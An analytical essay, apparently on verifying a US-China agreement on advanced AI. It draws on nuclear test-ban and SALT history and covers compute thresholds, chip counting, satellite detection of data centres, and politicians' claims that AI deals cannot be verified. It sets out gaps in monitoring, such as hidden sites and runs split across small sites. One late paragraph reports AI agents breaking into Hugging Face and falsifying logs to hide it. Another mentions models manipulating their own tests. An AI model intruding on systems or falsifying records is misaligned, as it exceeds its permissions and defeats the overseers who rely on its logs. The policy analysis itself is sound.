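A sincere objector should welcome research that would settle the doubt, at least when the burden is small. This test gives the clearest result in the threshold case. According to van der Vink and Paine, Congress was told in a July 1986 inter-agency report that seismic monitoring inside the Soviet Union was a possible area for US-Soviet cooperation. A year later the White House rejected the monitoring stations while complaining that seismologists had no hard data. Kennedy's government, by contrast, paid for research that led it to reduce its own demand for inspections.

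The test can mislead, though. Governments withhold intelligence to protect their sources even when publishing it would help a treaty they want, as the Carter administration did with satellite pictures during the SALT II debate. Research that weakens the case for a treaty can also be honest and useful. Albert Latter's work on decoupling raised doubts about a test ban, but the effect was real and negotiators needed to know about it.

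Work on monitoring can also be a way to delay, as Frank Gaffney said of the CORRTEX cable method. Van der Vink and Paine suspect that Soviet weapons scientists, who welcomed the method, also hoped it would divert pressure at home for a complete end to testing. Their suspicion is speculative, but people on both sides may want the talks to focus on the wrong instrument.

The other side's conduct can also create doubt. During a test flight, a missile radios data on its performance to engineers on the ground, and the United States used to intercept these signals to check Soviet compliance with limits on missiles. Moscow began encrypting the data in the mid-1970s, after its spies had learned how well American satellites could intercept it. According to Krass's SIPRI chapter, SALT II allowed encryption unless it impeded verification, but did not clearly define what counted as impeding it. If an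 American complained in 1980 that he could no longer verify Soviet missile tests, Moscow had helped to create the problem. Before asking whether an objector is hindering work on verification, one has to ask who made that work necessary.

### Supporters who promise too much

The same model shows that a supporter's talk about verification can be equally irrelevant. Someone who values a treaty at 10 and puts the harm from undetected cheating at 5 will accept the treaty at any *p*, even 1. If he tells the public that he supports the treaty because it is verifiable, his stated reason has no effect on his decision.

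Supporters often say more than the evidence allows. The Soviet foreign ministry in 1963 and Daryl Kimball in 1999 both claimed that smaller tests could be detected than the evidence supported. Mackby (2014) reports in *The CTBT* that Kerry, by then secretary of state, told foreign ministers in September 2014 that the test ban treaty was "verifiable" and its monitoring system one of the great accomplishments of the modern world. The system is impressive, but the treaty bans every nuclear explosion and no network can detect them all, so "verifiable" is true only if one adds how large an explosion must be to be detected.

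Gallagher, who supports the treaty, explains that its defenders need senators from both parties, so they try to present it as a technical question that should be above politics. She thinks this often backfires, because it hides the political motives of opponents who rely on claims that nobody can disprove. It also sets a standard that the treaty is bound to fail later. Kyl, for example, could treat the failure to detect xenon from North Korea's 2009 test as a broken promise, although the monitoring network had detected the explosion.

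Supporters have a stronger case if they admit that small tests may escape detection and argue about how much a cheat would gain from them, as William Cohen did in 1999. His side lost the vote, but opponents had to answer him by naming something useful that a cheat could learn from a small explosion, as C. Paul Robinson tried to do. Robert Floyd, the head of the monitoring organisation, has likewise been careful to say that he is less confident of detecting tests below about 500 tonnes. A senator who hears that figure can ask a weapons designer what China could learn from a 400-tonne test.

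## What could be checked in an AI agreement, and what would remain in doubt

Nobody can yet say how large the smallest secret project that monitors could confidently detect under an agreement on advanced AI would be, as Floyd's 500 tonnes did for an earlier case. That size would depend on what the agreement required, and Daley has described a requirement precise enough to examine.

In his example, the United States and China promise to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute, and to let a joint technical body monitor it. In a training run, developers pass large amounts of data through an AI model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing sites to keep tamper-evident records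 of how they used their chips. The technical body would compare reports from these records with lists of chips. If they did not match, it could ask for managed access of the kind the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

This rule gives each country warning of what the other is building but does not limit what either can build. A government that wants to train a model can declare the run and go ahead, so it gains only surprise by cheating. Under a ban, it would also gain the model. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, weaker monitoring should be enough when cheating gains a country less. But Daley concedes that a country expecting its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to give such a warning.

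The difficulty of monitoring depends heavily on the threshold. A run of *C* operations on *N* chips takes a time

$$t=\frac{C}{N\,s\,u}$$

where *s* is the speed of one chip and *u* is the share of that speed that the run achieves. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison, performs about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. If *u* is 0.4, an illustrative value, the times are as follows.

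| Threshold, in operations | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Existing laws and proposals use all three levels. California regulates developers who train models above 10^26 operations, and the European Union requires safety evaluations above 10^25, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group whose draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24.

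### Checking declared chips

Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe visits to data centres where inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers at known places, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove the chip was nearby. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place, so this method needs chips that resist tampering better than today's.

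A chip count shows a site's capacity but not how the site has used it. To check past use, Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting". The site keeps a log of its work, and monitors verify enough of the log to show that the remaining chip-hours could not add up to a forbidden run. They could do this by repeating a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust not to leak the contents, but those computers have yet to be built.

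Even careful accounting would leave a margin of error, which matters at a large site, as it does at a large plutonium plant. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips accounts for 95 per cent of its chip-hours over a year. On the assumptions in the table, the other 5 per cent could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is six times a threshold of 10^25 and close to what the research group Epoch AI estimates for training GPT-5. The unaccounted operations at two such sites could together exceed 10^26.

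Governments cannot yet check such logs even at home. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no existing rule with a compute threshold has an independent technical way to confirm the training compute that developers report. This would weaken any international promise, because a government that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they comply. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* therefore recommends that states treat domestic registries, licences and audits as part of their security.

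The most detailed case that monitoring could work is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 18 experts and described six "layers" of verification, each meant to be able to reveal a violation on its own. Three layers use devices: security features built into the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

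The device layers will probably remain open to circumvention until engineers make substantial progress. Some built-in security features are already common, but China would have to trust features designed by Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust features designed by Huawei. Both countries could examine an external tap before installation. Some versions of the tap would fit existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware. Researchers also have to learn how to recognise jobs written to fool the check, and how much power a genuine job should use.

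Until such devices work, inspectors can do some of what the devices are meant to do. Scher and Thiergart stress that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology. If monitors still could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the host could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this enough to prevent violations at sites under control, and treat shutting down a whole facility as the last resort. They leave out legal and commercial costs, which would be large where the same chips served banks and hospitals.

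The claim that nobody can verify activity at a declared site may therefore mean only that nobody can verify it without inspectors. That is still a serious objection if a government has good reasons to keep inspectors out. The table shows what each check would require.

| Check | Does it exist? | Access it depends on | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, with cameras | Yes | Entry to data centres | Undeclared chips |
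| Tracking new chips from the factory | Method available, no registry | Makers' records and factories | Chips sold earlier |
| Satellite images | Yes | None | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is computing |
| Power records | Yes | Help from electricity companies | Sites that resemble other heavy users |
| Usage records with repeated jobs | Needs development | Records and a trusted computing site | Jobs designed to deceive |
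| Devices in or beside chips | Partly; most need development | Installation and upkeep | Tampering, and chips without devices |
| Challenge inspections | Yes, in other treaties | Entry at short notice | Places nobody suspects |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Safe contact with staff | Small, loyal teams |

### Looking for undeclared chips

Nobody can attach a tap to a chip that has not been found, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verification would fail first with hidden chips. New chips are fairly easy to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could follow each chip from the factory or, in the worst case, stop production. Chinese factories would have to admit monitors too, and Koopmanschap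 and Barten do not examine how either country would check the other's enforcement.

The chips already sold are the harder problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only about 15 per cent to specific buildings. It was looking only for large facilities, and intelligence agencies could probably find more. After allowing for owners whom researchers could still identify, Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips may remain unaccounted for. This is a very loose upper limit on the largest hidden site, since those chips need not belong to one owner.

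American export controls show how hard it is to track chips. The United States forbids sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips, and by November 2026 the Justice Department was leading a criminal inquiry. That month, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), a new rule ordered overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries to identify who was using their chips. A proposal to track the chips themselves was still before the Senate. An AI agreement would begin with the same gaps in the records, but it would give the United States a right to ask China for information.

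Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission. About 10,000 H100s give off some 10 megawatts of heat and usually need cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. In one test, a classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. Electricity records have a similar limit, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy, steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit of 10,000 chips comes from one analysis of public data, so the true limit may be lower. They could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

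An opponent of an AI agreement could fairly cite this finding. By the arithmetic above, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about a month. If the threshold were 10^26, a run that reached it would take most of a year, giving monitors more time to find the site through spies, informants and electricity bills. A threshold high enough to enforce may therefore be too high for governments worried about smaller models.

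A developer could also divide a run among many sites too small to attract attention. Rahman modelled this and found it feasible at extra cost, even when every site stayed below the size that MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to register. MIRI, his employer, has no obvious interest in finding weaknesses in its own proposal, although the finding also supports its call for stricter registration. The largest published experiment with the method used about a hundredth of the compute of the runs he considers feasible, so his figures for large runs are uncertain. Scher and Thiergart had considered slow connections between groups of chips a promising safeguard, because chips must exchange much more data to train a model than to answer questions in text. Rahman thinks limits on a site's connections are now too easy to evade. He recommends combining a chip registry with whistleblower programmes,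 challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work.

Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes would work. Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. If 100 people know about a secret training run and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63 per cent. With 20 people, it is about 18 per cent. A government that chose its staff carefully and watched their families would reduce both figures.

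The same caution applies to all six layers. If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers failed independently, one violation in 64 would escape all six. If only the three personnel layers were ready, one in eight would escape. But those three are not fully independent, since a state that can frighten potential whistleblowers can also coach the staff whom inspectors interview.

### Models that escape the count

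Even a perfect count of operations would become less useful with time. Developers keep getting equally good results from less compute, and Rahman uses an estimate of a threefold improvement a year for the first and largest stage of training. If that continued for two years, a run of about 10^25 operations would produce what takes 10^26 today. A developer could then stay well below the threshold and declare nothing. Governments could lower the threshold to keep up, but hidden sites are harder to detect in that lower range.

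The threshold would also become too low as training runs grew. Training compute for the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate, the largest runs would be 16 times bigger after two years. Ordinary commercial runs would cross a fixed threshold more and more often, and the declarations would be less useful for identifying which runs deserved attention.

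Some improvements require no large training run. As Daley notes, a developer can give an existing model new abilities by letting it use more compute on each answer. A developer can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, or adjust a finished model for a new purpose. Daley accepts that compute would be a temporary indicator. He defends it for the near term because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, so it produces evidence before anyone can use the model.

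Evidence of a secret training run has to arrive quickly, because the owner of a finished model can copy it. Daley argues that monitors who discover a run after it ends have gained information but no warning. The United States was late to find the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the radar was still standing. By contrast, a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips would be over in a month, and inspectors who arrived in the second month could not be sure of finding every copy of the model. The agreement would need monitoring during the run, a rapid right of challenge and consequences settled beforehand.

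A country might also steal a model and gain its abilities without training anything, and every chip count and usage log would still be correct. Scher and Thiergart therefore list protecting model weights from theft among the preparations governments should start early.

Punishment may also become a weaker deterrent. RAND's researchers modelled two rivals racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities. As the rivals come to believe that AGI is near, less time remains to punish a cheat, so even reliable detection deters less. Someone who expects AGI within a year or two could therefore reject the declared-run rule even if they accepted every technical claim about how well it would work.

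### What monitors would learn about everything else

A large computing site may serve commercial customers, scientists, intelligence agencies and the armed forces at the same time. To find out whether a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might ask how many chips it used, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were computing. Daley points out that this information could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable work. This is the kind of problem Coe and Vaynman describe, and a Chinese or American official could sincerely refuse such access because of it.

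Daley's central claim is that the usual remedy, better analysis, can make agreement harder. Suppose that China fears exposing its laboratories' work and offers only monthly totals of chip use. The totals leave the United States unsure whether somebody has split a large run into pieces. American analysts then use better AI tools to combine the totals with satellite pictures, power use, job advertisements and scientific papers. The tools may reveal an undeclared run, but they may also reveal when a laboratory will finish its next model. China has to consider what still better tools could extract from the stored records, so it offers less. The United States, now more uncertain, asks for more, and its domestic critics cite the uncertainty to demand a stricter standard.

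Daley does not show that this chain of events has happened in any negotiation, and the test-ban talks are a counterexample. Better seismology led Washington to ask for fewer inspections, and the two sides moved closer together. But seismometers outside the Soviet Union recorded tremors and very little else that Moscow wanted to hide. Daley's argument therefore seems right about tools that extract more information from records of mixed activity, but wrong about tools that show only whether a state is complying. Better chip counts would probably help, while better analysis of usage logs might not.

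Daley proposes that negotiators make the monitoring "filterable", meaning that the inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he calls it a conjecture that filtering would work against a hostile state across a whole agreement. He also wants laboratories, chipmakers and government agencies to test monitoring methods together before negotiating positions become fixed, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for the test ban, but much faster.

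Some preparation of this kind has begun. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers examine three approaches, based on human oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure. They describe the mechanisms as varying in maturity and say that practical arrangements both countries could accept need more research and testing.

### Easier rules and harder ones

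NIPP objects that AI is a general-purpose technology and does not suit the counting and capping used in arms control. This objection is weaker against the declared-run rule than against many others, because monitors would be checking chips and operations, which can be counted. A rule requiring each country to declare every data centre above 10 megawatts would be even easier to check. Satellites could confirm much of the declaration, and it would reveal little about what the sites were for.

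The MIRI draft treaty would be much harder to verify than the declared-run rule. It would set a low limit on the size of a run and also allow only approved training methods in runs large enough to need monitoring. To check the method, inspectors or their devices would have to examine how a developer trains its models, which is among the things developers most want to hide.

Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must test powerful models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, before releasing them widely. Monitors would have to confirm that the developer released the same model it tested, without getting a copy of that model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined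 state. Even a genuine result would not settle whether the model was safe, because the science of such tests is still at an early stage.

Rules about how a system will behave are even harder to verify. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Inspectors under the INF Treaty, for example, distinguished SS-20s from SS-25s by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would reveal harmful behaviour in an AI system before it occurred.

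In November 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a rule of this harder kind. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor this. They have also not settled which operations count as major or how much a person must do. An officer who approved a machine's plan after ten seconds might satisfy the agreement, and satellite images could not show whether he had read it.

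## Who says an AI agreement cannot be verified, and how the claim fares under the tests

Trump accepted an understanding on military AI that neither government has shown how to monitor. Two months earlier, his adviser David Sacks had argued against a deal to slow AI development because nobody could monitor it. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency chief until the spring of 2026 and still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he told Fox News in September that it would be impossible to verify whether China honoured any commitment on AI. He said the Cold War had been different, but "in this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify."

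The comparison helps him less than he suggested, since American officials said throughout the 1980s that they could not verify Soviet compliance with a limit on nuclear tests. His technical claim is also too broad, because he applied "we can't verify" to all commitments, when whether it is true depends on what an agreement would limit. Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site and satellites could find a very large hidden one, but both might miss a secret site with 10,000 chips.

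### Reasons that monitoring would not touch

Sacks had other reasons to oppose restraint. In June he warned that too much regulation at home could cost the United States its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September he said that the fear of AI was becoming a panic, that the risks were manageable and that he did "not want to stop" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also told AI companies that they were free to slow down on their own, but he accused them of impure motives and said that METR, a research group that tests their models, was too close to one company's investors and staff to be independent (ANI, *If they can't do it, step aside*).

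In November, just after the Democrats won control of Congress, he predicted that they would require federal approval of advanced models and that this would lead to "a surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Such a law would apply to companies that American officials can inspect, so this objection has nothing to do with hidden Chinese computers.

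Trump's stated worry is losing the AI race, and none of the remarks quoted here is about cheating. In September he wrote that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that on 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he then told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

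Others warn that China would go on if America stopped. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on 22 September that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relayed the remark from Reuters. This is a good argument against an American moratorium that China does not join, but it has little bearing on a mutual one, where the difficulty would be finding out whether China had stopped.

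*The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that some American hawks would negotiate with China, but only after extending the American lead in AI. They put that lead at six to twelve months and want to extend it to as much as two years by closing gaps in export controls. They expect that China would then prefer an early deal to a more lopsided one later. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. This dispute is about the terms of a deal, so perfect monitoring would not settle it.

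### Analysts and companies that do raise verification

In September 2025 Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, summarised a set of papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. The papers treated traditional arms control as "ill-suited" to artificial general intelligence and proposed other arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses. A year later the subject was much more prominent, because AI companies were asking to slow down.

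Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote that a meaningful pause would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, and would require that "each can verify that the others have actually stopped". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes this passage to explain why the race can't slow down. Anthropic had also noted that the world has built verification systems for other complex technologies, so it was not claiming that this condition was impossible to meet.

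In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies slow the rate at which their models improve. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Amodei (2026) sets out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". He told CBS that a joint speed limit with China would probably be very difficult.

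A columnist in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* thinks that nobody has built a way to measure that speed. Amodei had offered the SALT agreements as a model for his limit, but the columnist objects that SALT capped missiles, which satellites can count, while a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The columnist is right about satellites, but inspectors inside the building, with records of how the chips exchanged data, would have a better chance of telling the two apart. Measuring how much of the research the AI had done would be harder still.

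The column also reports a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. They model a race between a leader and a laggard and get four outcomes:

- both pause
- both race
- the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up
- both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will carry on

Monitoring matters most in the last of these situations, because it can remove the fear that keeps both sides racing. It would not help if both governments preferred to race. Much of the argument over verification is therefore about which of these situations the United States and China are in.

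Shlomit Wagman, who once ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, gives the most direct reply to Sacks in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims instead to make cheating detectable, with consequences bad enough that countries are better off complying. This is close to Harold Brown's defence of SALT, but Brown could say roughly how large a Soviet breach would have to be to matter, and nobody has yet done the same for AI.

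### The Chinese reply

Chinese commentators direct the accusation of cheating at the other side. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst quoted in the same Sputnik article, said that no company would actually slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". China's foreign ministry called Amodei's essay "fearmongering", and the state newspaper *Global Times* called it a Cold War playbook. These critics could point to the essay itself, in which Amodei wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China as well as a joint slowdown. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must keep their lead.

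Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, said substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. The United States could meet this demand, unlike a demand for certainty, but it does not meet it now. No federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026), an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

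On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for advanced AI). In it, the companies state that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless*, a former official who had negotiated binding security agreements with companies wrote that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise.

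Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind a service offered to the public, but no outside evaluator has a right to stay inside a laboratory while it develops a model, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. So even if every American company admitted evaluators, the US government would have no Chinese counterpart to compare findings with.

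### What the governments agreed on

The United States and China agreed to resume official talks on AI safety after two years without any. Before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump to seek common rules for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng for about eight hours and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

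The summit produced a dialogue, with its next exchange due by November, and a promise to set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel limits AI development or has any means of verification or enforcement. It classes both as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of misunderstanding.

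That same week, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations. They wanted mandatory testing and outside review, and they wanted governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also asked the UN to consider a body, somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could set standards and verify compliance. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), the signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but neither the United States nor China.

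A body of this kind could not inspect most of the leading laboratories without the United States and China. It could still matter because, as Daley points out, any real system would need help from other states that host chips and cloud services. Those states could keep registers and admit inspectors before Washington and Beijing agreed to anything. The call commits its signatories to little, so it is not yet known whether they would accept that burden.

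Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their understanding that human beings should take part in military decisions made with AI "was not included in any written statement released after the talks", VOA reported. Bessent described the understanding in a television interview the next day. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more broadly that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The leaders did put a position on nuclear war in writing. That same day Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must not be fought, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

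### Applying the tests

Neither government has yet published a draft limit on AI development with terms for inspection, so nobody has had the chance to accept or refuse one. The most informative test is to see what an objector does once the other side meets his demand. That can't be done yet, though other tests give partial answers.

| Who | What better monitoring might change | Work to reduce the doubt | Reading |
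|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Little, on a slowdown: he thinks the risks manageable and wants development to go on | Attacked the evaluators' independence without naming better ones | Probably a pretext against a slowdown; no verdict on narrower rules |
| Trump | Little, on broad rules; perhaps something on "moderate" ones | Agreed to talks and an incident channel | Open opposition to broad rules, so no pretext; no verdict on the rest |
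| Amodei and Anthropic | Perhaps a great deal, on a speed limit; less on a pause | Admitted outside evaluators | Consistent with a sincere objection, but untested |
| Chinese officials and state media | Unclear, because export controls are a large part of the complaint | Agreed to the same talks and channel | No verdict |

The case against Sacks rests on his own words, but it has limits. He has not said publicly whether he would accept a slowdown that inspectors could police perfectly. In one September interview he also gave a reason that does depend on China, saying that it would "race ahead" during an American pause. His other objections might not apply to a rule that only required countries to declare large training runs, because development could continue under it.

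Someone who believes Trump's slogan could reject an AI agreement for either of two reasons. If the winner takes everything, then *L*, the loss from undetected cheating, is enormous. If a deal is worth 10 and *L* is 1,000, a state must refuse unless the chance of undetected cheating is below 1 per cent, which no attainable monitoring could promise. Someone who believes the slogan could therefore sincerely find every AI agreement unverifiable. But someone who believes it and also expects to win has little reason to want a deal at all. Trump says that the United States is leading "by a lot", which makes the second reason more likely in his case.

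The administration's acceptance of the Shenzhen understanding looks inconsistent with Sacks's standard, because a count of chips is far easier to check than a promise that a person will be involved in a decision. Bessent answered that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", since the United States would still try to stay ahead. Donald Rumsfeld had defended the Moscow Treaty in much the same way. The position is consistent if the rule does not disadvantage the United States. It also suggests that the administration objects to other AI agreements at least as much because they would hold the United States back in the race as because they are hard to check.

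Anthropic's position is harder to judge than the table suggests. The company admitted evaluators before any law required it, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that they have begun work. He also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, so even a perfectly verified pause might not satisfy him. A company that will restrain itself only if others verifiably do the same can also keep competing for as long as verification is missing. Both points are consistent with the company being sincere.

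The Democratic victory could change American policy without any new finding about chips. Public opinion already leans towards restraint. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an Associated Press–NORC poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. As restraint becomes more popular, a technical objection will become more useful to people who now oppose restraint openly.

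### Preparing before the bargaining

A joint trial like the American and Soviet one of 1988 would give both sides evidence to argue about, and could be much cheaper. Each government could choose one data centre doing harmless work and let the other's specialists try to tell training from ordinary use. The host could secretly start a few training runs and count how many the visitors missed. It could also record what else the visitors learned, which would test Daley's fear that better monitoring gives away more secrets.

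A trial at declared data centres would reveal nothing about hidden ones, just as the cable tried out in 1988 did not help find secret nuclear tests. Neither government would be eager to run a joint test of the search for hidden data centres, because it would reveal how well its spies and satellites can search.

Experts could begin work before there is a treaty, as the seismologists of the Group of Scientific Experts did for twenty years. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability. But neither the US nor China has much official capacity for this work. By Delo's figures, the main US testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's institute has nearly $90 million. In China, many of the best specialists work at private institutes, which cannot require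 companies to open their models. An expert group would have far less time than the seismologists had, and it would need access to current models, which the companies guard closely.

Governments could also agree on standards before they know whom the standards will favour. In 1963 they argued over whether to have three inspections or seven without having settled how small a secret test could be and still matter. Wagman usefully proposes that the two countries name warning signs in advance and agree which steps in development must slow down when the signs appear. Her examples include a jump in chip use, AI doing much more of the research by itself, and models that try to manipulate their own tests. Outsiders might notice the jump in chip use, but probably only people inside a laboratory would see the others.

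An AI agreement would need a rule for breaches that no government intended. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a VOA report. If inspectors found a false log at a data centre, it might mean that a state or a company was cheating, or that an AI system had changed the record without being told to. The agreement could borrow the "whoops" clause of the 1974 threshold treaty and also require the state to report the breach and preserve the evidence.

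The two governments have started with notification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably assign technical staff. The Tribune also says they would need to agree on a threshold, and adds that the nuclear hotline of 1963 worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

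Such a rule has an advantage over a limit on training, because the country whose computers an agent attacked may find the evidence itself. If a Chinese hospital's network went down and investigators traced the attack to an American agent, Beijing could compare its findings with what Washington had reported. Over several incidents, each side would learn how honest the other's reports were. It would learn much less about accidents that stayed inside a laboratory, which a government might hide to avoid revealing what its best model could do.

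### Whether early agreements need verification

Some analysts think verification can wait. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi did not need a formal agreement and had only to "create political space" by acknowledging the risks to both countries. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants each side to see enough of what the other fears to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. The Cold War hotline offers some support for this view. It had no inspectors, but it helped Washington and Moscow avoid miscalculation during the Middle Eastern wars of 1967 and 1973. The two governments added nuclear risk reduction centres in 1987 and later also used them for cyber crises.

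This works when both sides gain from telling the truth. A state that wants to prevent an accidental war has no reason to warn falsely that its own system has gone wrong. The argument is weaker for promises of restraint, which a state could gain from breaking. It also assumes that states will keep reporting, but in 2023 Russia stopped sharing the military information that European states had exchanged for years under a similar arrangement.

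C. Paul Robinson argued the opposite in 1999, when he opposed the test ban on the grounds that unverified agreements bind only honest parties. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best evidence for his argument. But the United States had already renounced biological weapons when it signed the treaty banning them, so the harm to it was a lack of warning, because the treaty gave it no way to inspect Soviet facilities.

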